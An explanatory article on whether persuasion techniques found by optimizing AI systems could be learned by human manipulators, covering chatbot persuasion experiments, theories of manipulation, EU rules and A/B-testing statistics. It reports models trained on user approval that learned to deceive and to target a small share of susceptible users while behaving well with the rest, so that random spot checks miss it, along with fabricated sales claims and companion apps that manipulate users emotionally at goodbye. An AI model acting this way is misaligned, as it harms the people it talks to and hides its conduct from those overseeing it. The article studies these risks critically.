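# When persuasion techniques discovered by optimizing AI transfer to human manipulators

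## What does it mean for a persuasion technique to pass from AI to people?

Persuasion is any deliberate attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Salespeople, fundraisers, politicians and fraudsters have mostly learned it from each other and from experience. They may now also be able to learn it from software that companies and researchers tune using records of how people respond. Online shops test rival versions of a page, social networks rank posts by the clicks they expect, and AI developers can train chatbots on conversations that changed people's minds. All of this produces evidence about what persuades people, and someone who studies it may be able to use the same techniques without the software.

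Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave elite competitive debaters a tool for studying the chatbot that had beaten them at changing strangers' minds. The debaters could talk to it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. If one of them worked out how the chatbot persuades people and later took a job with a political campaign, or with a firm that sells worthless investments, they could use the technique there. The worry is that optimizing AI systems could make human manipulators better at their work, including people who never use the AI and whom no AI company can cut off.

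### The optimization loop

Optimization means repeatedly changing a message or a system and keeping the changes that score better on a chosen measure. For example, a charity might write two versions of an appeal, one opening with a named child and the other with a statistic, send each to a random half of its mailing list, and count the donations. It then tests the better version against a new one and repeats the process. After fifty rounds, the appeal may look quite unlike anything the staff would have written from scratch, and they don't need a theory of why it works to get there.

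Each round of that procedure is an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns people to see different versions of something and compares how they respond. Because chance alone decides who sees which version, a gap in donations too big to be luck must come from the wording.

A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees on a video site or social network, runs the loop much faster and with less human involvement. The variants are the posts or videos it could show. The measure is usually engagement, such as clicks or viewing time, and the software keeps updating its predictions so that items like those that held people's attention rank higher for similar users. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) raises the possibility that such a system has an incentive to make its users more predictable rather than serve the tastes they already have.

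With chatbots, the loop can run over whole conversations. For example, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue political issues with people and recorded how far each person's opinion moved. They used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be given the conversation so far. Then, in new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 candidate replies at every turn (20 in a later study), the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. More directly, the researchers also trained chatbots to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Both methods are kinds of post-training, the further training of a finished language model to make it better at a particular aim.

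People can learn very different things from each of these systems. An A/B test gives a result that anyone can read, such as that version B raised more money. A recommender's results are stored in numerical predictions about users, and a reward model's are stored in the weights of a neural network. The engineers who built them may be unable to state what pattern either one has picked up, but they can still read the outputs, meaning the posts that ranked highly and the replies that scored best. In every case, truth and fairness don't affect the score unless somebody includes them in it.

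### Transfer, assistance and substitution

People use phrases like "AI-powered persuasion" for situations that need separate names.

A technique transfers when people learn it from an optimized system and then use it without the system. One example is the debater who has studied the chatbot and now argues on doorsteps. Another is a call-centre worker whose employer has turned test results into a playbook (the written scripts and rules that an organization gives to the people who persuade on its behalf), even if the worker has never heard of the tests.

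In assistance, a person does the persuading but sends or follows text that AI supplies at the time. For example, a fundraiser in a text chat might copy a donor's objection into a chatbot and paste the answer back. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in the 2026 experiments to prevent this, since otherwise AI would have written some of the "human" messages.

In substitution, an AI system does the persuading in place of a person. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 election. Campaigns give such bots approved material and instructions. The bots can hold thousands of conversations a day, and sometimes try to change the voter's mind.

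A rough test for most examples is whether the persuader can still use the technique without the AI. The campaign loses its bot conversations and the fundraiser has to improvise again, but the debater carries on as before. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction outside persuasion. Some machine discoveries become part of what people know how to do and can outlast the machine, while others remain available only through a tool. The paper's example of a tool is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists can use its answers but have not so far gained new intuitions about folding from it. Players of the board game Go, by contrast, seem to have absorbed ideas from AlphaGo, the system that defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

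Real cases mix substitution and transfer. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that campaign bots also gather data on what each voter wants, which campaigns use to shape later messages. If a candidate then uses a line of argument at a rally that did well in the bots' chats, substitution has led to transfer.

Substitution, assistance and transfer each need different evidence. An experiment in which a chatbot out-argues people is evidence about substitution, but it doesn't show that people can learn to do the same. If a firm's sales rise after it gives its staff AI-suggested replies, that is evidence about assistance. Testing for transfer requires removing the suggestions and observing what the staff do without them. Even a persuader who sounds just like a chatbot may not have learned from one, because people flattered, told sad stories and piled up facts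 long before computers. A claim of transfer therefore also needs evidence that the technique came from AI, such as training materials or a record of how the person argued before.

The distinction also matters for policy. An AI company can train its model to refuse certain requests, monitor conversations and close accounts. These measures can interrupt substitution and assistance while they are happening, at least for persuaders who depend on that company's model. They might also make a technique harder to learn. But once a person knows the technique, safeguards built into a model can't stop them from using it on their own.

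European law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only under several conditions, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes. Someone must be selling, supplying or using an AI system, and the system itself must deploy the technique. The technique must also materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban therefore doesn't cover a salesperson who has memorized the same technique and uses it over the phone, though ordinary law on fraud and unfair selling may still apply.

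Labelling rules also fail to cover transfer. "Disclosure" has two senses, and one is identity labelling, which means telling people that they are talking to an AI or reading text it wrote. The AI Act's duties on this began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), providers must design AI systems to inform users when they are dealing directly with an AI, and organizations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must label it unless a human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. A campaigner who properly reviews an AI draft before publishing it would therefore seem to need no label, and one who speaks from memory certainly needs none.

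The other sense is research disclosure, meaning what researchers make public about a study, anything from the headline result to the prompts, transcripts and models. The 2026 experiments involved decisions about both identity labelling and research disclosure. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. They published their data, code and 24 example conversations but withheld the other transcripts, partly because these often contain personal data and partly because someone could use transcripts marked with how persuasive they were to train a persuasion model.

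### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Hardly anyone objects to persuasion itself. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the term to cover rational persuasion (influence through reasons and evidence), manipulation, and acts that mix the two. Manipulation is, roughly, persuasion that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement. Lying to a pensioner about an investment is clearly manipulation, but philosophers disagree about less clear cases.

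One account, which the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to get someone into a state of mind that the manipulator regards as faulty, such as a false belief or unwarranted guilt. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk calls this the most influential view but rejects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out a difficulty with the account, which is that nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail look manipulative but need not involve any trick.

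In Klenk's own account, manipulation is a kind of carelessness. The manipulator chooses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals any reason for the other person to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes, and need not believe that anything about the method is faulty.

The two accounts differ on the sort of technique that optimization tends to produce. Suppose a canvasser's playbook says to use the voter's first name and pause before asking for support, because that version did best in a test. The canvasser believes every word of the script and doesn't want to mislead anyone, so this is not manipulation on the trickery account. It may well be on Klenk's account, since a name and a pause give the voter no reason to support the candidate, and nobody involved asked whether they did.

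Klenk's account also applies better to the software itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out content, notifications and page designs and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour. Such an algorithm could plausibly settle on influences that anyone would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that nobody can rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it, because there is no agreed definition of manipulation or reliable way to measure it. The drawback of Klenk's account is that it would also count a good deal of ordinary advertising as manipulation, and perhaps even wearing a smart suit to a job interview.

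Whether an influence bypasses reason is not a reliable test of manipulation either. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this test includes some influences that aren't manipulative and misses some that are. For instance, people accept much of what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, which is hardly manipulation.

Whichever account of manipulation is right, a technique can be manipulative even when it serves a good cause. The same paper counts it as manipulative to have an AI guilt-trip someone into giving to charity. A respectable technique can also serve a bad cause. For a fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a chatbot to share concrete facts about what donations to the charity Save the Children achieve. This is an honest way to raise money, but a fraudster with an invented charity could make the same kind of appeal with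 false facts. Research on such techniques is therefore dual-use, meaning that researchers do it for a legitimate purpose but others could use the results to do harm.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

In most of the experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, from 0 to 100. They then have a conversation or read a message, and rate the statement again. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which encounters the persuader, or a control group, which does not.

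The control group is there because answers drift even when nobody argues. People think twice, or answer carelessly the first time. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and afterwards the treatment group averages 58 and the control group 51. The persuasive effect is 7 percentage points (pp), because one of the eight points would have come anyway. In practice researchers usually fit a regression, which in its simplest form is

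$$\text{after} = a + b \cdot \text{before} + \tau \cdot T + \text{error}$$

where $T$ is 1 for people who met the persuader and 0 for the control group, and $\tau$ is the effect in percentage points. Including the first rating removes much of the noise that comes from people starting in different places. Experiments with human persuaders need a further adjustment. Twenty conversations by one gifted debater are not twenty independent pieces of evidence about debaters, so the 2026 model of Hackenburg and colleagues has a term for each persuader, as well as one for each participant, since many took part several times.

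Percentage points (pp) are easy to misread. An effect of 7 pp could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a few people shifted a lot, so it does not mean that 7% of people changed sides. Percentage points also differ from relative figures, which can make the same gap sound larger. If one persuader has an effect of 8 pp and another has an effect of 10 pp, the second effect is larger by 2 pp, or by 25% in relative terms.

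Effects from different studies are not always comparable, because control groups differ. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), the control group received information cards that already favoured one side. The DeepMind study therefore measures how much a conversation adds to some one-sided reading, and the same chatbot would presumably show a smaller effect there.

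A changed rating also doesn't show that a person will act differently or that the change will last. Some studies measure behaviour as well. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give away any part of a £1 bonus, so an effect of 1 percentage point meant one extra penny per person on average, and Akbulut and colleagues asked people to commit in principle and then with money. Some studies also check whether effects last. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues did so after one month, and the 2026 one did so for attitudes after roughly five to ten months. The participants in all of these studies were recruited online and had agreed to take part, unlike someone who gets an unexpected call from a stranger. Some may also have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for, and a control group does not fully remove that problem, because only the treatment group has just heard the argument.

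The score also doesn't distinguish persuasion from manipulation, since a lie and a sound argument that each shift opinion by 7 pp get the same score. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count the manipulative cues in an AI's messages separately from any change in readers' beliefs or behaviour. They treat the cues as a sign of process harm, which is the wrong of trying to subvert someone's judgement, whether or not the attempt works. They treat the change in belief or behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

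## What do AI systems optimized for persuasion discover?

The most detailed evidence comes from the 2025 Levers study (named after the paper's title), in which Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on past conversations. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults. Most participants spent about nine minutes messaging a chatbot instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues.

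The researchers randomly varied which of 19 language models each person talked to, what post-training the model had received, which persuasion strategy its prompt (its written instructions) described, and whether it had any information about the person. They then used another AI system to find and check 466,769 factual claims in the conversations. On a sample of these claims, its accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

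### How the reward model picks a reply

A reward model learns from examples whose outcome is already known. Suppose someone's support for a sugar tax rose by 12 points over an old six-turn conversation. The researchers cut each such conversation into overlapping pieces, starting with the first turn, then the first two turns, and so on up to the whole exchange. The model was trained to predict from each piece how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It could then make the same prediction about a conversation still in progress.

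The researchers also gave the model side tasks, such as predicting the person's next message and whether the person would give the latest reply a thumbs-up. They had no direct interest in the answers, but the tasks helped stop the model from memorizing chance patterns in the training data.

In a live conversation, the reply that the participant sees is

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r_i} R(h, r_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

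where $h$ is everything written so far, $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the chatbot's drafts, and $R$ is the reward model's estimate of how persuasive the conversation will be if a given draft goes out. If three drafts about the sugar tax score 5.8, 6.1 and 7.4, the person gets the one that scored 7.4 and never learns that the others existed.

This procedure selects among drafts that the chatbot would have produced anyway, without teaching it anything, and the drafts all use the same strategy. A chatbot instructed to tell stories drafted a dozen stories, and the reward model could not choose statistics instead. Hackenburg and colleagues think that a reward model free to choose across strategies could do better. The system also can't discover a reply that the chatbot would never write, because it only picks the best of a dozen fairly ordinary ones.

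### Which changes made the chatbots more persuasive

The levers differed a good deal in strength.

| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to open-source chatbots | +2.32 pp | 7.3 pp |
| Adding the reward model to AI companies' own chatbots | +0.63 pp | 9.8 pp |
| Prompting for facts and evidence instead of using a basic prompt | +2.29 pp | 8.3 pp |
| Giving the chatbot information about the person | +0.43 pp | 8.5 pp |
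| Training a model with ten times the computing power (predicted) | +1.59 pp | 10.6 pp |

The paper's headline result is that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. The average gain from the reward model was smaller, at about 32% for open-source chatbots and 6% for the companies' own. But it raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B by around 50%, from about 6 to about 9 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B is a free model that people can run on a good laptop without an AI company's permission. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model made it at least as persuasive as a much larger and more expensive version of GPT-4o.

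Imitation did much worse than filtering. When the researchers trained chatbots to copy the most persuasive conversations, the effect rose by only 0.26 pp, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that much of a successful conversation has nothing to do with its success, and the chatbot copies those parts too.

Some of the largest differences in persuasiveness came from developers' own training. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.62 percentage points and its March 2025 version had an effect of 11.76, although the two models are thought to be about the same size. OpenAI changed the post-training between the two versions, but outsiders don't know how.

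Personalization had a weak effect, which is striking given the worry about "microtargeting" since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The Levers researchers tried three methods. The simplest put the person's opinion and their reasons for it into the prompt, and the others also built age, gender, party and ideology into the training. No method increased persuasion by more than 1 percentage point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one in the United States. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the Levers chatbots were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message. The Levers study had very large samples, so it was better able to detect differences of a few points.

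### Facts, true and false

The most effective of the eight prompts in the Levers study was an instruction to lead with evidence, especially facts that the person was unlikely to know. It beat the basic prompt, an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, by 2.29 pp. The next best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 pp. Two well-studied strategies did worse than the basic prompt. These were deep canvassing, which means drawing out a person's views at length before making a case, and moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values.

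Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the pattern to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, true or false. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more (a correlation of 0.77), and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of persuasion.

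The correlation is very uncertain because it compares only eight prompts, and the researchers' range for it runs from 0.09 to 0.99. They also randomized the prompts rather than the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence probably also changes a reply's tone and structure and makes it sound more authoritative, and any of these changes could account for some of the persuasion.

Information density doesn't seem to explain all of the reward model's effect, either. On the open-source chatbots, the reward model raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. This estimate is rough, because the per-claim figure comes from comparing prompts and may not apply to a reward model. But if it is approximately right, most of the gain came from choosing replies that were better in some other way, which the study doesn't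 identify.

Chatbots that supplied facts also tended to be more persuasive in experiments on real elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this study and the Levers study, report that the American conversations moved support by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. That is more than political advertising usually achieves, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. (In the Levers study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.) Lin and colleagues classified what the chatbots did into 27 strategies and found that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success.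 Emotional appeals and attempts to head off objections were rarer and less persuasive.

This is weaker evidence than the Levers prompts provide, because the chatbots had instructions to stay respectful and factual, and the researchers classified whatever the chatbots did. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas the Levers prompts told the chatbots not to reveal that aim.

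An AI may not even need to choose facts to suit the listener. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 had to persuade either people or a "rational bot", a program that needed specific pieces of information and could penalize irrelevant ones. Providing a lot of information failed with the bot but worked on people, even though o3 made little effort to find out what they didn't already know. This fits the small gains from personalization. If people respond to the amount of information, knowing a lot about them beforehand doesn't help much.

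The chatbots also became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Across the Levers study, the checkers rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, they rated 62% of claims as accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. The reward model reduced the open-source chatbots' accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

To estimate the combined effect of all the settings, the researchers used a statistical model to predict which combinations would persuade best, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These had an average effect of 15.9 percentage points, or 26.1 among people who were initially opposed. They contained 22.5 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. This is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

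The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one chatbot to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across all the conditions, making more false claims did not increase persuasion once the total number of claims was held constant. It is more likely that the chatbots ran short of accurate facts and kept making claims anyway.

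The loss of accuracy also depends on what the optimization rewards. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), training language models only on how far they shifted beliefs made misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, substantially more common. But combining explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded could improve both its conduct and its persuasiveness. Developers therefore don't have to give up persuasiveness to get honesty, though those who don't care about honesty can leave it out of the reward.

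An exploratory analysis suggests that people have some resistance to falsehood, and that it may be strongest at the start. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pooled four experiments in which AI persuaders argued for true or false answers with people who disagreed with them. The AI prevailed 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it did not. Nearly all of that difference came from people's first trial, where the figures were 82% and 60%. By the last trial they were 81% and 78%. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* was therefore a little too strong in describing AIs, in its summary of the two 2025 studies, as equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie.

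### Getting people to act

Manipulators usually want people to do something, such as sign, vote or pay. The techniques that work best for changing opinions are not the best for getting people to act.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition, with their own names and email addresses. There were two experiments with 14,779 participants between them. Conversation with the chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. (These are percentages of people, not points on an opinion scale, so in the second experiment about 20 more people in every hundred signed.)

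The second experiment compared eight strategies, all from earlier work on persuasion. The information prompt from the Levers study was among the best at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, raising signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan exactly when, where and how they would act, a technique called implementation intentions, raised signing by 21.2 points. Leading them through small, escalating commitments, from a shared value to an explicit pledge, raised it by 20.6 points. A prompt that described all the strategies and let the chatbot choose raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

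Participants' reports fit this pattern. In the first experiment, the versions of the chatbot from which people felt they had learned most also changed their attitudes most (a correlation of 0.87), but perceived learning had no detectable relationship with signing. Attitudes moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to political scientists' distinction between persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters, who already agree with the petition but may need a push to sign it.

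Facts may still be useful for getting people to act, since 16 extra signatures per hundred people is a large effect. The researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing, but they had only 15 versions of the chatbot to compare in one experiment and eight in the other. The eight strategies also differed by at most 7.5 points on signing, so a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the participants were paid to take part in the conversation.

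The kind of fact may also matter. One of the eight strategies gave people concrete evidence of what a single person's action achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues later chose that strategy, rather than general information about the cause, for a chatbot that competed with professional canvassers to raise money for charity.

### Optimizing for approval, sales and time spent

In these experiments, people wrote the strategies and the chatbots carried them out. Other researchers have instead given a model a goal and looked at what it learned to do.

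In an early example, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The reward was approval from simulated users, like a thumbs-up in a chat app. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a tester who sampled conversations at random would see little wrong.

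In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied AI models competing for an audience. Two small language models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another AI model played twenty simulated people, who chose the message they preferred from each pair. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

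After training, the models won more often but also behaved worse on nearly every measure. A pitch for a watch case mentioned a "soft and flexible silicone material" that wasn't in the product description. A candidate who had been described as a defender of the Constitution was now described as an opponent of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78.

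The paper reports most of these changes as relative increases, which look large because the behaviour was rare to begin with. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, was from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Deceptive marketing rose 14%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. In one case, disinformation became less common after training, falling from 7.78% of the other model's social media posts to as low as 5.53%.

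The simulated audience saw only the messages, without the product description or news article to check them against, so an invented detail carried no risk. Real customers can sometimes check. When El and Zou showed pairs of product descriptions to human participants, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, but these participants didn't have the product to check against either. One of the two models hardly improved at sales, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose by as much as 57%, so here too some of the dishonesty looks more like a by-product of the training than the reason it worked.

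Companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner, aim to keep users on the app for longer. Most of them earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so they make more from users who stay. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had an AI model play a user who chatted briefly with six popular apps and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps replied to the goodbye with emotional manipulation 37% of the time on average, and the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

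The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. From most to least common, they were protesting that the user was leaving too soon, suggesting that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing the user to answer a question, hinting at something the user would miss by leaving, writing as if physically holding the user back, and ignoring the goodbye.

To test the tactics, they had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then gave each person either one of five manipulative replies or a polite farewell. All five tactics kept people longer than the polite farewell did. After a reply saying that the companion had one more thing to say before they went, people sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the polite farewell. But the participants weren't enjoying themselves. Statistically, curiosity explained the success of the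 "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every group. In a sample of the continued chats that the researchers read, three-quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving.

This is good evidence that the tactics are common and that they work, at least for a few minutes. It doesn't show that optimization discovered them, because De Freitas and colleagues couldn't see how the companies had built their apps. Designers may have written the tactics into the prompts, or the models may have picked them up from romantic fiction. The mix of tactics also gives some reason to doubt that anyone had tuned these replies carefully. The two most common tactics in the apps, protesting that it was too soon and hinting at hurt, were the two least effective in the experiment, while the "one more thing" tactic made up only about 16% of the manipulative replies. A system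 optimized to keep people talking after a goodbye should have used the more effective tactics more often. But the apps may have been optimized for something else, such as whether users came back the next day.

### Is any of this new?

Go players learned from AlphaGo because it played moves that strong players had not thought worth playing. None of these studies reports a comparable discovery in persuasion, meaning a technique that experienced persuaders didn't use, or considered a mistake, until an AI system used it successfully.

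The techniques found in these studies tend to have precedents. Hackenburg and colleagues connect the persuasive power of information to theories of opinion formation from 1986 and 1992. Asking for small commitments before larger ones goes back at least to a 1966 experiment on the foot-in-the-door technique. De Freitas and colleagues relate the farewell tactics to older research on curiosity and to "dark patterns", website designs that steer people against their own interests, such as an opt-out button labelled "No, I like paying full price". People also learned to pad sales pitches and blame an enemy within without the help of computers.

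This is weaker evidence against novelty than it seems, because the studies were poorly suited to finding anything new. In the Levers and petition experiments, the researchers supplied the strategies, so the results could only rank known methods. Where researchers studied chatbots' unprompted behaviour, they sorted it into existing categories. The reward model had the best chance of finding something new because it was optimized only for the outcome, but it was choosing among drafts from models trained on human text. If it did find an unnamed technique, that technique probably accounts for some of the gain that the number of claims doesn't explain, and someone would have to compare the winning and losing drafts to identify it.

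The AI behaviour that looks least like human persuasion depends on scale. A chatbot can produce 25 relevant-sounding claims in a few minutes on any of 707 subjects. It can also treat 2% of its users badly and the other 98% well, across millions of conversations. Human fraudsters also look for vulnerable people, but the ability to do so within a product that treats most users well comes from the product itself, so a person couldn't learn it by watching.

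The research published so far fits fairly well with the view that optimization mostly ranks methods people already knew, but the rankings contained some surprises. Some political scientists had argued that facts do little to move people who reason in defence of their own side, and that appeals to identity and values should do better. The Levers study found the opposite, at least when a chatbot makes the argument. It also found that personalization, which had alarmed people for most of a decade, had the weakest effect of the factors it compared.

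### What a ranking is worth to a manipulator

A ranking of persuasion techniques mostly saves manipulators effort. A dishonest campaigner who believed the Levers results would stop paying for detailed voter profiles and spend the money on finding facts that voters hadn't heard. They would also see no measurable gain from adding deliberate lies to an argument already full of claims. But the same results suggest that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, which helps people who have no true facts to offer, such as those promoting a fake investment scheme or charity.

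For a campaign that talks to a million voters, a gain of 2 percentage points could matter in a close race. It is less useful to a fraudster, who needs to convince a few people completely. An average shift in opinion among paid volunteers is weak evidence of how often that happens. A fraudster who plans to disappear after the first payment also has less to lose from tactics that leave a bad impression. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the farewell tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and speak badly of it, which would worry a company that depends on subscriptions.

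A ranking can also mislead people who apply it to the wrong target. An organizer who used the best prompt from the Levers study to collect signatures would have picked the worst of the eight strategies in the petition experiments, which yielded 7.5 fewer signatures per hundred people than the best one. Since all eight worked, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the harder problem is getting people into the conversation, and a list of techniques doesn't help with that.

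The largest uncertainty is whether the techniques rank the same when a person uses them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that storytelling and deep canvassing may have done badly because a chatbot was using them, for example if people feel that an AI has less empathy. In field experiments, human canvassers have durably changed attitudes through long, attentive conversations. A human manipulator who dropped that approach because it ranked low for chatbots might be giving up something people do well to recite facts at a rate only a machine can sustain.

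## How does a pattern in the data become a rule that people can follow?

A person needs an optimized system's finding in words to use it without the system. Somebody has to record each version of a message and how people responded, estimate which versions did better, describe how the more successful versions differ from the others, test that description on new material, and write it down as advice. An organization can skip the test and still produce a playbook that looks finished.

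Companies that analyse recorded sales calls go through similar steps, but news headlines are easier to study because one publisher's tests are public.

### The Upworthy archive

Upworthy, an American website, tested the headlines of every article it published. Its writers and editors made several packages for each story, each with a headline and usually an image. The site showed each visitor one package at random and counted the clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) released the records of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, covering 150,817 packages, 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks. The average package reached about 3,600 visitors, and roughly 1.5% of them clicked.

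Upworthy ran the tests to get traffic, so editors watched the results come in and stopped a test when they felt they had seen enough. Nobody calculated beforehand how many visitors a test would need. The editors' dashboard gave each package a "significance" score, which compared it with earlier packages on the same pages. The score did not measure statistical significance, and the engineers kept changing its formula.

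For about six months the randomization probably failed too. According to Matias (2024), a cache, which stores copies of web pages to handle heavy traffic, seems to have served everyone the same package for a while and then switched to another. This may have affected 22% of the tests. An outside researcher discovered the problem about ten years later after noticing uneven visitor numbers. Seven research teams then repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially. Rules based on thousands of tests can survive a fault like that, but an editor who drew lessons from a dozen tests in the autumn of 2013 could have been misled.

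### How luck fills a playbook

Suppose 10,000 readers see headline A and 1.2% of them click, while another 10,000 see headline B and 1.5% click. B has 150 clicks to A's 120, which looks like a clear win. To judge whether luck could explain the gap, divide it by the typical size of the gaps that luck produces:

$$z = \frac{0.015 - 0.012}{\sqrt{0.0135 \times 0.9865 \times \left(\frac{1}{10000} + \frac{1}{10000}\right)}} \approx \frac{0.0030}{0.00163} \approx 1.84$$

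Here 0.0135 is the click rate for the two headlines combined, and 0.9865 is the share of readers who didn't click. By convention, a result is statistically significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below -1.96, because two equally good headlines would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. B falls just short, because two equally good headlines would differ by at least this much in about 7% of tests.

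One doubtful winner does little harm, but a newsroom may run hundreds of tests. If it runs 400 of this size, and one headline really is better by 0.3 percentage points in only 40 of them, about 45% of those 40 will reach significance, which gives 18 genuine winners. Of the 360 tests with no real difference, 5% will reach significance by chance, which gives 18 false winners. Half of the newsroom's "significant" winners are therefore flukes. If the editors ignore significance and study whichever headline came out ahead in each test, 360 of their 400 examples reflect only chance.

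Stopping a test early produces more false winners. If an editor checks the results five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as $z$ passes 1.96, the false-winner rate rises from 5% to about 14%. In the imaginary newsroom, that means about 50 false winners instead of 18.

Even when headline B really does outperform headline A, one test can't show why. B may be shorter, contain a number and address the reader as "you", and any of these could have mattered. Editors looking for what their winning headlines have in common can try any number of explanations. If they check 100 features that have no effect, about five will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Those five can go into the playbook with real data behind them, and the writers who follow them will have no reason to doubt them.

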